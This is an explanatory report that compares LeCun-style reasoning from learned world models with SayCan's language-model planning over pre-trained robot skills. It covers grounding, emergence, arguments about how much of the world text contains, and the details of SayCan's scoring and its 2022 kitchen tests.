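# Reasoning from a Learned World Model and Language-Model Planning over Pre-trained Skills

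## What grounding, reasoning and a world model mean here

Reasoning from a learned world model and language-model planning over pre-trained skills are two ways for a machine, usually a robot, to decide what to do next. In the first, the machine learns to predict how its surroundings change when it acts, and it plans by comparing predicted outcomes. Some researchers who favour this approach expect reasoning to develop from such predictions, with language added on top. In the second, a network trained on text picks each step from a list of short behaviours the robot has already learned. SayCan, a robot system Google published in 2022, is an early example. The terms used to compare the two approaches, especially "grounding" and "reasoning", each have several meanings, so it helps to define them using a single example.

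*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced SayCan, uses an example to explain why a language model alone makes a poor robot controller. A person tells a kitchen robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model might reply, "You could try using a vacuum cleaner." That is reasonable advice from one person to another, but it is useless if the kitchen has no vacuum cleaner or the robot cannot work one.

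In SayCan the language model scores a fixed list of phrases instead of writing free text. Each phrase, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table", names a behaviour the robot has practised, and the system weights its score by a learned estimate of whether the robot would succeed at that behaviour now. The robot carries out the behaviour with the highest weighted score, the system adds its phrase to the text so far, and the scoring starts again. For the spill, SayCan's plan was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person and stop, leaving the person to wipe the table.

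A system built on prediction would start from the puddle. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a design in which one module proposes a sequence of movements, a world model predicts the scenes that would follow, and a cost function scores those scenes. The system revises the proposal until the cost is low, makes the first movement or two, looks again and repeats. In the kitchen, it might compare a future in which the gripper drags a sponge through the puddle with one in which the gripper knocks over a second glass. It could do this without having been taught a behaviour called "wipe the table", but someone would have to supply a cost that is low when the table is dry, since the spoken request does not contain one. This example is a thought experiment, whereas SayCan's plan ran on a real robot in a real kitchen.

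### Skills, values and predictions

A language model assigns a probability to a string of text by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the words before it, or p(w₀, …, wₙ) = ∏ p(wⱼ | w₀, …, wⱼ₋₁). Besides generating text, the model can use these probabilities to rank phrases that someone else wrote, and SayCan depends on this ranking. For example, after "I spilled my drink, can you help?", the phrase "find a sponge" should be more probable than "find an apple".

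A skill is a short behaviour that the robot has already learned, with a text label. The behaviour comes from a policy, which is a rule or network that maps what an agent observes to what it does. SayCan's policies take a camera image and the label, and output movements of the arm, gripper and wheeled base.

A value function is a learned estimate of future reward from a given state, assuming the agent then follows a particular policy. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 at the end of an attempt if the robot had done what the label described, and 0 otherwise. Human raters watched videos of the attempts, and two out of three had to agree. With these rewards and no discount for later ones, the value is the probability of success. If the robot picks up the sponge in 80% of attempts from where it stands, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. SayCan treats its value functions as estimates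 of affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what a situation lets an agent do.

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action: p(next state | state, action). In practice the "state" is often a latent state, a vector of numbers that a network computes by compressing the camera image and other inputs. The output is a probability distribution because the same push on the same sponge can have different results. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) warns that researchers use the term inconsistently. Some mean an explicit model of this kind, which a planner can run forward to simulate a future. Others include any network whose internal representations capture predictive regularities, even if it has no separate part that a planner could run forward. From here on, "world model" means the explicit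 kind. Whether a language model contains something similar in implicit form is a disputed empirical question.

Value functions and world models both concern the future, but only a world model predicts what the scene will look like. The value of "pick up the sponge" might be 0.9, which estimates how well the attempt will go but contains no information about the glass next to the sponge. A world model might predict a scene with the sponge in the gripper and the glass on its side, without rating whether a toppled glass matters. If the person now wants the glass moved and the puddle left alone, a value function for fetching sponges is no help. The world model still applies, and only the cost function has to change, because, as Oh explains, a world model separates how the environment responds to actions from what anyone wants done there.

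A system can use both a world model and a value function. LeCun's design includes a trained "critic" that estimates future cost, much as a value function estimates future reward. The critic is there partly so that the system doesn't have to run its compute-heavy world model far into the future.

### Three senses of grounding

Ahn and colleagues write that language models "are not grounded in the physical world". This could be a claim about what words refer to, what a robot can do, or what will happen if the robot acts.

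Referential grounding is a link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find that each string of characters leads to more strings, and never to anything the characters are about. Harnad was writing about the AI of his day, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and he asked how such symbols could have meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people give them when they read them. He added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help either. Learning from such a body of text is close to how a text-trained language model learns, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the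 problem to text directly.

Harnad proposed grounding a basic set of words in the senses. A system first learns to recognise horses and striped things from its sensor input. "Zebra" can then be defined as "horse" plus "stripes". The new word is grounded through those two, so someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that linking words to sensory representations is not enough to ground them, because it links one internal representation to another and leaves open how the sensory one connects to the world. They also argue that having a body or being trained on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. On their account, reference depends on having the right causal history, which some language models fine-tuned on human feedback may already have. If they are right, whether a language model controls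 a robot arm does not settle whether its word "sponge" refers to sponges. They add that their account is not a claim that the models understand anything.

Harnad said that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for modelling minds, and that if ungrounded symbols produced all the performance AI wanted, there would be no reason to demand more. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

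Feasibility grounding links a system to the world through estimates of which actions can succeed now. In SayCan, value functions provide these estimates. Ahn and colleagues call this "world-grounding", and use "task-grounding" for the language model's contribution, the probability that a skill is the right next step for the request. If no sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" should get a low value, whatever the language model's score. The value function doesn't need to represent what the phrase means. If the engineers had trained it on code numbers instead of phrases, "skill 17" could get the same value as "pick up the sponge", say 0.9, when a sponge is in reach.

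Predictive grounding is a link through a model that predicts the results of actions, and whose predictions the system can check against what happens. Suppose the world model predicts that one pass of the sponge will halve the puddle, but the robot makes the pass and sees that the puddle has spread. The difference between the predicted and observed scenes is an error the system can learn from, and LeCun's design uses the observed state as a training target for the predictor. The original SayCan had no equivalent. Its only feedback from the environment came through the value functions when it chose a skill, and the SayCan paper lists as a limitation that the system could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high value. For example, a robot that dropped the sponge on the way to the table might continue with the delivery anyway.

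So SayCan has feasibility grounding without predictive grounding. Some recent world models can predict, but their predictions are not directly linked to language. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that systems such as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC predict the results of a robot's actions in a purely visual latent space, which offers no direct way to compare a predicted future with a sentence. Users therefore have to give the goal as an image. For a single pick-and-place task, V-JEPA 2-AC needs a final goal image and two images of intermediate stages. A robot using such a model might predict quite well what a sponge does to a puddle, but it could not act on "I spilled my drink" without an image of the same table dry.

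An object detector that reliably labels sponges "sponge" has the kind of link between name and object that Harnad wanted to start from, but it doesn't estimate what the gripper can hold or predict anything about puddles.

The senses overlap in places. A world model trained on the robot's own movements can predict failed grasps as well as successful ones, so it also provides feasibility estimates. A model trained only on videos of people cleaning could correctly predict that a wet vacuum will clear the puddle, but this would not help a robot that cannot hold the hose. Language also constrains the latent state. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that a planning space grounded only in value may not be enough when people give open-ended goals in words, because the state has to preserve the distinctions that words can express. For example, a state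 that records the presence of a graspable sponge but not its colour is insufficient when someone asks for the blue one.

### Reasoning and Craik's small-scale model

In this report, reasoning means using intermediate steps to reach a conclusion or plan that was not already stored. This is narrower than LeCun's usage, which covers any process of satisfying constraints or minimising a cost function. The definition leaves out understanding and consciousness.

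Some awkward cases remain. LeCun describes training a policy to reproduce the actions that his planner found by simulation, so that the system can later act in a single pass without simulating. On this definition, the planner reasons and the policy mostly does not, even if both move the arm identically. SayCan's sponge plan is harder to classify. It has steps whose order matters, but the language model was surely trained on plenty of text about spills and sponges, and its prompt contained worked examples of plans. We can't tell from the finished plan how much of the sequence the model assembled and how much it recalled.

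The idea that reasoning might consist of running a model forward is older than modern computers. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that people and animals may hold in their heads a "small-scale model" of their surroundings and possible actions. They could then use the model to test options, pick the best one and prepare for situations that have not happened yet. In Craik's example, an engineer can work out whether a bridge design will bear a train without building several bridges and testing each one. He broke the process into three steps: translating the external situation into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into the world, by building the bridge or by recognising that a prediction has come true.

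Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. It need not look like the original. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was an arrangement of pulleys and levers, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies in a way that closely tracked the water level. Craik also held that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. For the kitchen robot, this means that a world model can be accurate for sponges but wrong for glass, and a robot whose planner relies on it equally for both will sometimes break a glass.

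LeCun cites Craik as an early source for the idea of world models, and the connection is clear enough. Craik's symbols could be words, numbers, gear positions or patterns of nervous activity, provided they paralleled the process they represented. He did not claim that physical prediction comes before language. A language model whose internal states tracked the kitchen closely enough would also fit his description.

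### Weak and strong emergence

Claims that reasoning "emerges" from prediction can be weak or strong. In this report, weak emergence means that reasoning becomes possible when a designer adds a search procedure to a learned world model. Strong emergence means that training produces planning or reasoning inside a network that was given no planner. Philosophers use both terms differently.

The system that Li and colleagues built is an example of weak emergence. They trained a network on recordings of robot movements without language labels. Given the current camera frame and a candidate arm movement, it predicts how an existing video-language model would represent the next video clip in its latent space. In the team's simulated tests, a planner took twelve candidate movements, obtained a predicted future for each, and ran the one whose future best matched the instruction. It completed 87% of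 288 tabletop tasks whose images and instructions were absent from training. When the team removed the predictor and scored its input directly, success fell to 9%, roughly what picking at random from twelve would give. The predictions clearly matter, but the designers supplied the procedure that compares them and chooses a movement. All twelve movements also came from earlier demonstrations, so the planner never had to invent one.

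The example of strong emergence is DRC, an agent that learns by trial and error and has no built-in world model or search procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied it playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck for good. The researchers found planning-related concepts in the agent's internal activity and traced how plans formed there. When they intervened on those plans, the agent's behaviour changed, which is much better evidence of planning than a correlation between activity and moves. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as an ability to benefit from extra computing time before acting, and the learned procedure strongly resembled a search running forwards and backwards at once.

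The result shows that planning can arise in a network without anyone building it in. But it comes from one agent in one puzzle, and that agent learned from reward rather than from predicting what it would see next. It is therefore much weaker support for the idea that learning to predict the physical world would be enough to produce planning.

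## The argument that reasoning should come from a model of the physical world

The case for starting from physical prediction rests mostly on how children and animals learn, and on doubts about text. Results from trained networks play a smaller part. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He has a stake in the answer. He left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. His 2022 position paper is still the fullest statement of the case. He argues in prose rather than in numbered steps, but the argument has roughly this form:

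1. Infants and animals learn how the world works mostly by observation, before they have language or without ever having it.
2. This knowledge is what people call common sense.
3. Reasoning and planning consist of using it to predict consequences.
4. Text carries too little of it.
5. So machines should learn it from sensory data and attach language later.

### Watching, and throwing toys on the floor

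In LeCun's account, an infant's knowledge builds up in layers. Depth comes early, because the way the view changes as the head moves is best explained by every visible point having a distance. Depth makes objects stand out as separate things that can hide one another. The infant can then learn that objects don't vanish or teleport, and that some move predictably while others, such as people, do not. Notions like gravity and inertia "can emerge on top of that", followed by cause and effect, and then by linguistic and social knowledge. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), infants discover at around nine months that unsupported objects fall.

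There is decent evidence that infants pick up regularities without reward or instruction. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites studies in which infants show surprise at physically impossible events. It also cites a finding that six-month-olds can tell monkey faces apart as well as human faces, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost the ability with monkeys.

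The same paper makes the claim of learning "mostly by observation" harder to defend. It separates learning from observation (System A) from learning by acting (System B). Learning to walk belongs to System B, because infants start by rolling and crawling and eventually wobble upright, rather than starting by copying adults. Even newborns turn towards faces and voices, so they select some of the data they learn from. LeCun's own favourite example also involves acting rather than passive observation. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how babies come to understand gravity, and LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who systematically throw their toys on the ground and watch them fall. He calls this doing the experiment, which seems right.

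The difference matters because a learner that only watches has trouble telling causes from correlations. A network trained on thousands of hours of kitchen video would learn that cloths and puddles occur together, but it would have less evidence about whether cloths remove puddles or wet cloths leave them behind. As LeCun points out in the interview, watching is sometimes enough, since astronomers predict the motions of the planets very well without being able to push one. But a robot has to predict the effects of its own actions, and Dupoux and colleagues list the gap between observed patterns and the ability to act as a limitation of System A.

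Human infants seem to learn about physics and language together, at least at the start, so it isn't quite accurate to say that they understand the physical world before language. Between six and twelve months, they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their native language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones, and in the same months they work out that things fall. Animals are a clearer example of physical reasoning without language, since a cat plans its jumps without learning a word.

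Infants and cats also start with a nervous system that evolution has structured and a timetable for its development. Dupoux and colleagues accept that no organism begins life as a randomly initialised network. Some of what evolution supplies is very simple. A newborn's interest in faces, for example, may be only a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. A world model that starts from random weights has none of this, so how quickly infants learn physics is weak evidence about how much video a machine would need to learn the same things.

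### Common sense and consequences

LeCun hypothesizes that common sense is a collection of world models that an agent can use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. An agent shows common sense when it fills in what it can't perceive. For example, a driver who hears the crunch of metal nearby knows there has been an accident without seeing the cars.

This is partly a definition, so it is hard to refute. It works well for glasses, sponges and crunching metal, but less well for the rest of what people mean by common sense. Someone who says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" wants the table dry and would be annoyed to get the answer "yes". Knowing that requires knowledge of people and how they talk. LeCun's definition includes such knowledge, because his collection of models extends to knowledge acquired through language. But then some common sense comes from language, and the argument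 for learning first from sensory data covers only the physical part.

Studies of animals give some support to the claim that reasoning consists of predicting consequences. Dupoux and colleagues describe recordings from rodents that pause at a decision point. During the pause, the rodents' place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations, replay recently visited places in forward or reverse order, much faster than the animal could run. Researchers have linked this replay to near-term planning. Humans and some other animals can also solve multi-step tool problems without trial and error. But animals often act from habit too, and they switch between habit and planning depending on how stable the rewards are and how well they know the task. So prediction is one way brains choose actions, and probably the most important one in new situations.

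None of this requires predictions about the physical world. A chess player who thinks three moves ahead predicts consequences that follow from the rules of chess. In the interview, LeCun himself explains search using chess and Go programs, in which one component proposes moves, another rates them, and the program explores only the promising branches. Such a program and a kitchen robot's planner both combine predictions with a procedure for comparing them, but only the robot needs to know about physical things such as puddles.

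Mathematics is a difficult case for LeCun's argument, and he treats it as an exception. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on an October press event in Seoul, he says that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on his remarks there the same day, gives his explanation that language models do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much less predictable. That may well explain why robots have been harder to build than theorem provers, but it doesn't show that reasoning in general should come from a model of the physical world. If systems trained mostly on text can produce new mathematics, then at least one demanding kind of reasoning does not depend on having learned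 physics from sensors. LeCun left this possibility open in 2022, when he ended his discussion of reasoning by asking whether the kind he proposed could cover every form that humans and animals are capable of.

### How much of the world is in text

The argument depends largely on the premise about text, which LeCun usually defends with a calculation. The slides for his April lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), give the numbers. A large language model typically trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text averaging about two-thirds of a word. At three bytes per token, this is 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumes two million optic nerve fibres carrying about one byte per second each, so the child has received 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.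 He concludes that the child has seen more data than the language model. In late November, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he drew the stronger conclusion from the same calculation that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI.

The arithmetic is correct but doesn't support that conclusion. The two totals are so close that counting four bytes per token instead of three would put the language model ahead. More importantly, bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child looking at a wall receives nearly the same bytes from one moment to the next, while the writer of a page of text has already compressed it by deciding what was worth writing down. Children also ignore most of what reaches their eyes. Dupoux and colleagues stress that the senses deliver far more than an organism can use, so it typically attends to only a subset. A child born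 blind receives almost none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes, yet grows up able to reason and with plenty of common sense.

The same figures better support an argument about supply. The 20 to 30 trillion tokens in the calculation are nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, while people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube in about half an hour. If developers are running short of good text, as Dupoux and colleagues suggest, video is the obvious place to look for more data. But learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text. LeCun told Manyika that he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before a simple form of prediction turned out, to his surprise, to work very well for text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of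 video.

LeCun's other reason for doubting text, which he gave in 2022, is that much of human common sense doesn't appear in any text, so what language models have picked up is shallow. It is plausible that people rarely write down what everyone already knows, such as that a full sponge drips when a robot lifts it. How much of this knowledge a network can recover from indirect hints in text is an empirical question.

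Some of LeCun's recent work suggests that text contains more than this premise implies. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a small network on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, without showing it the images. The network learned to give similar representations to two texts about the same scene, rather than to predict the next word. The researchers then compared it with DINOv2, a network trained only on images. For each item in a test set of about a thousand image-text pairs, they found the ten nearest neighbours under each network and counted how many appeared in both lists. The overlap was 18.4%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The best language model they tested reached 15.4%, with 72 billion parameters to the small network's 109 million.

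So a network can learn a fair amount from words alone about which scenes look alike, but next-word prediction is an inefficient way to learn it. Some of the problem is therefore the training method rather than the text. But image captions are among the most visual kinds of text, and with an overlap of 18%, most of the neighbours still differ. Knowing that two kitchens look alike is also very different from knowing what happens to a glass when a gripper nudges it. Balestriero and LeCun note that their analysis doesn't cover networks that predict the results of actions, the kind a planner needs.

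### Errors that build up word by word

LeCun's second objection to language models concerns how they produce text rather than what they learn from it. He made it in a 2023 post, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) restates it before arguing against it. Suppose each token has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. By this argument, long chains of thought will almost always fail.

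The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that later tokens never correct an earlier mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which also predicts that quality falls with length, makes the last assumption explicit. It scores an answer by its distance from a reference text and assumes that adding tokens never reduces that distance. This is reasonable for a phone number but wrong for a worked solution in which the model writes that 7 × 8 is 54, corrects it to 56 and reaches the right result.

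Models do this routinely, as Arbuzov and colleagues point out, and it is the most direct reply to LeCun. They also argue that only some tokens are risky. Studies they cite suggest that roughly 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, while grammar and nearby words largely settle the rest. If only those tokens could go wrong, still at a rate of 1%, a 1,000-token answer would have about 90 chances to fail and would be entirely right about 40% of the time, compared with one time in 23,000 if every token carried that risk. But if the share stays at 9% as the text gets longer, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, the number of critical tokens has to grow more slowly than the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and describe their whole model as a synthesis of other people's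 evidence rather than a derivation.

Reasoning can also fail more often if errors aren't independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which mistakes left in the text make later ones more likely, so that the failure rate at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate with no earlier errors and c measures how much errors spread. If q were 1% and c were 0.05, the failure rate at step 50 would be about 11%. The paper doesn't fit these parameters to any real system. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) provides some evidence for the effect. Models were worse at the last digit of an arithmetic answer if the digits before it were wrong, even though the last digit doesn't depend on them. The same result shows that the models could in some sense tell correct digits from incorrect ones, which a model must be able to do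 to catch its own mistakes.

Errors also compound in LeCun's alternative. To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds each predicted state back into the world model to get the next one, and his Brown slides describe the model as working "auto-regressively in representation space". A small error in the first predicted state therefore affects the second, and so on. His design deals with this by acting briefly, looking again and replanning. That is sensible, but a language model does something similar when it runs its own code and reads the error message. The compounding argument therefore gives little reason to prefer one kind of predictor over the other, though it is a good reason to check any long chain of predictions against reality.

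The remaining objection is that a pure language model doesn't search. In 2022 LeCun went further, writing that specifying a goal to such a model on the fly was essentially impossible. That now looks wrong, since people routinely give language models goals in ordinary sentences. He gave Manyika a narrower version. Some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He accepts that this is a form of search but calls it "very primitive". He thinks the search should run over abstract representations instead of words, which he says is how humans do it.

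### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscience fairly strongly supports half of that remark about humans. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two lines of evidence. First, brain imaging has identified a network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds strongly when people understand or produce sentences. It responds little or not at all when the same people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about what someone else believes. Second, some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all use of language, typically after a stroke, can still do sums, reason about causes and work out what another person is thinking. Conversely, some people speak fluently despite serious difficulties with reasoning.

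Together these findings make it hard to believe that adult human thought is a kind of silent speech, but they don't show that it is a simulation of the physical world. The brain areas that respond to logic and arithmetic are not language areas, and the evidence is compatible with several quite different kinds of non-verbal thinking.

It also has little bearing on learning. Most people with aphasia had decades of language before they lost it, and many learned arithmetic from a teacher who explained it in words. Deaf children who grow up without an accessible language come closer to learning without language. They can still reason in sophisticated ways, but lacking language does lasting harm to their cognitive development. So language does not seem necessary for thought, but having it early helps a lot.

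The inference is weaker still for machines. Language models are called that because they train on text, which leaves open what they compute, so they need not resemble the brain's language network with everything else missing. People write down proofs, recipes and repair manuals, and a network will predict the next line of a proof better if it can work out what follows from the earlier ones. Training could therefore produce machinery in the network that does the job of the brain's non-language areas. Researchers have to study the models themselves to find out whether it has, because evidence from human brains can't settle the question.

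### Which emergence the argument needs

LeCun uses the word "emerge" for intuitive physics, and he speculates that common sense may emerge from learning world models. He doesn't say the same of reasoning, which he leaves to a designed planner. Meta AI's 2022 summary similarly says that learning to predict the consequences of its actions gives a system something that "will allow it to reason and plan". In the 2026 interview he again says that a world model makes reasoning possible through an optimisation procedure. The argument therefore depends only on weak emergence and the more ambitious assumption that a network can learn the physics from raw sensory data, so evidence against strong emergence would weaken it little.

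Weak emergence is easier to defend, but it leaves a gap in the argument. If engineers supply the search, they can attach it to any model that predicts consequences well enough, including one that learned mostly from text. Sensory data is then preferable only if text-trained predictors are too poor, which is premise 4 again. That is quite likely for a robot arm, since few people have described the forces involved in wringing out a sponge, but it is much less clear for planning a journey or a legal argument.

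Dupoux and colleagues come closer to strong emergence. They propose a third component, System M, which decides when the agent should watch, act, or replay its memories, and they hope that learning from imagination will emerge from the combination. But they don't expect prediction alone to produce this. System M is fixed during the agent's life. An outer process modelled on evolution would shape it, and the starting state of the other two systems, by simulating whole lifetimes and keeping what works. Each lifetime is a single data point, so the process would need to simulate millions. Dupoux and colleagues call the proposal a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning of this kind is probably decades away.

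LeCun's own work also includes an alternative to the advice to attach language later. Balestriero and LeCun connected image networks to a language model trained separately on text, and produced working image captions by fitting a single linear map between them. They added language last, as the argument recommends, but the combined system also gained what the language model had already learned from text.

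## How SayCan chooses among pre-trained skills

SayCan also combines a language model with separately trained parts, but here the language model helps choose every step the robot takes. Google's engineers did not retrain the language model for robotics, and the robot's skills came from their own training data. Each skill has a text label, and SayCan multiplies the language model's score for that label by the skill's estimated chance of success in the current situation.

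### The scoring loop

Write ℓ_π for the label of a skill π. Given an instruction i and a current state s, the system runs this loop:

1. The language model receives a prompt containing worked examples, the instruction and the steps so far. It computes how probable each label is as the next step, p(ℓ_π | i).
2. The system estimates the probability that each skill would succeed from the current state, p(c_π | s, ℓ_π), where c_π is 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails.
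3. The system multiplies the two numbers for each skill and selects the skill with the highest product.
4. The robot carries out that skill, and the system adds its label to the prompt.
5. The loop repeats with a fresh observation until "done" has the highest product.

In symbols, the next skill is the π that maximises p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) · p(ℓ_π | i).

The reason for multiplying is that the designers wanted the probability that a skill makes progress on the instruction. That probability splits according to whether the skill works:

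p(progress) = p(success) · p(progress | success) + p(failure) · p(progress | failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, so the second term is zero. They also treat the language model's probability for the skill's label as the probability that the skill makes progress if it succeeds. This leaves the product of that probability and the probability that the skill succeeds.

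Both assumptions are rough. The formula counts every failure as no progress, so it treats a gripper that closes on empty air the same as one that knocks a glass onto the floor. If two skills have the same scores, SayCan has no basis for choosing one that fails harmlessly over one that breaks things when it fails.

The language model's score measures how likely a phrase is as the next line of text, which is not exactly the probability that the skill would be useful. If someone asks the robot to throw away a can and fetch a sponge, either job can come first, so the probability that a single obvious first step would get is split between two good ones. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling in a skill's label, or "a" where "an" belongs, can also distort its score, and that a prompt with too many examples about apples biases the scores for apples.

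SayCan's prompt has 17 examples, written as a dialogue in which a person asks "How would you...?" and the robot answers with a numbered list. The team chose this prompt by testing on 50 instructions in a text-only simulator they built. With no examples, SayCan planned about half of the instructions correctly if the team ignored whether the plan ended at the right point, and 10% if the plan also had to finish with "done". A single example raised the stricter figure to 64%, and all 17 raised it to 88%. The language model could therefore put many of the steps together without examples, but it needed them to end its plans correctly.

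### Training the skills and the success estimates

Ahn and colleagues list 551 skills covering 17 objects. The skills fall into seven families, including picking things up, placing them, opening and closing drawers, and driving to a location. A sentence encoder, which stays fixed during training, turns each skill's label into a vector. A single policy network takes that vector together with the camera image, so "pick up the apple" and "pick up the sponge" use the same network with different vectors.

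The policy learned by imitation. Over 11 months, people used virtual-reality controllers to record 68,000 demonstrations on ten robots. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, and the team kept 12,000 successful ones. Raters threw out episodes in which the robot hit something, disturbed unrelated objects or attempted something impossible.

The value functions came from reinforcement learning, mostly in a simulator, with a second network making the simulated images look more like real ones. The method, temporal-difference learning, trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the eventual reward for taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate towards

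reward + γ · Q(next state, next action)

where γ is a discount on later rewards. A successful grasp earns a reward of 1 at the very end. Over many updates this raises the estimate for the moment just before the grasp, then for the moment before that, and so on back to the state in which the robot first faces the sponge. The value of a state is the highest Q over the actions available there. Training the network took 16 of Google's TPU chips about 100 hours, plus 6,000 processor workers to generate attempts and compute targets.

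The team combined policies trained by imitation, which performed better, with value functions trained by reinforcement learning. The score for "pick up the sponge" therefore comes from one controller's training, mostly in simulation, while a different controller moves the arm. The score probably still reflects whether the sponge is within reach, which is most of what SayCan needs, but it may not reflect how often the robot will drop it.

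The raw values also needed rescaling. For picking, they generally bottomed out at around 0.2 when the skill was impossible and reached about 0.5 when it succeeded, so the team computed

success estimate = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2)

and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. A raw value of 0.35 becomes 0.5. An estimate of 1 therefore means only that the value function is at or above its usual maximum, and the robot may still miss.

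More surprisingly, picking was the only family in the main kitchen tests that used a learned value function at all. The team set the other estimates by hand:

- For "go to" and "find" skills, the estimate falls with distance, over a range of 100 metres. At five metres it would be 0.95, so within a kitchen it hardly varies. (The formula as printed leaves out the distance and always equals 1, presumably by mistake.) The robot already has the objects' coordinates, so "find a sponge" means driving to a known place.
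- "Put down" always gets 1.0. Ahn and colleagues judged that the language model was enough to ensure that putting down comes after picking up.
- "Done" always gets 0.1.

Another rule stops the system from choosing a skill it has already completed, such as driving to the table when the robot is in front of it. The drawer skills weren't consistent enough, so the team left them out of the main tests.

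### A choice worked through

This example uses invented numbers, except for the fixed values and the rescaling above. A person says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The robot is facing a counter with an apple on it. A sponge is out of view on another counter, three metres away.

| Label | Language model | Success estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
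| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.291 |
| go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| pick up the apple | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model scores "pick up the sponge" highest. But the camera shows no sponge, so the value function returns 0.23 for that skill, which rescales to 0.10, and SayCan chooses "find a sponge" by a wide margin. The apple is the easiest thing in the room to pick up, but SayCan doesn't choose it because the language model gives it almost no weight.

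The robot drives to the sponge, and the prompt now ends with "1. find a sponge". Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.80, and the value function returns 0.44 now that the sponge is in view. The 0.44 rescales to 0.80, so the product of the two scores is 0.64, and the robot reaches for the sponge.

Ahn and colleagues show the same pattern in a real run. The language model scored "pick up the sponge" highest, but the success estimate changed the choice to "find a sponge." They plot both scores at each step so a person can see which one determined the choice, and they present this readability as a safety advantage.

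Because "done" has a value of 0.1, the language model has to assign it about ten times the probability of a skill that is almost sure to succeed before the robot stops. In one run with a request for two sodas, the success estimates kept the robot from stopping after it had delivered the first can. They also make the robot stop if no other skill is feasible, because "done" then scores highest.

### The kitchen tests of 2022

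Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in an office kitchen and in a mock version of it where the robots had also trained. The tests used 15 objects and five known locations. The instructions ranged from single actions ("How would you let go of the coke can?") to multi-step requests, such as throwing away a spilled coke and then bringing something to help clean up. Some instructions came from crowd workers or from people in the office kitchen.

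Three raters judged whether each plan's skills could achieve the instruction, regardless of whether the robot carried them out properly. They separately judged whether the robot did what the person had asked. A plan or execution counted as successful if at least two raters agreed that it was.

With PaLM, a large Google language model, 84% of plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Skill execution therefore declined much more than planning did. When the plan was correct, the robot completed the task about 88% of the time in the mock kitchen and about 74% in the real one.

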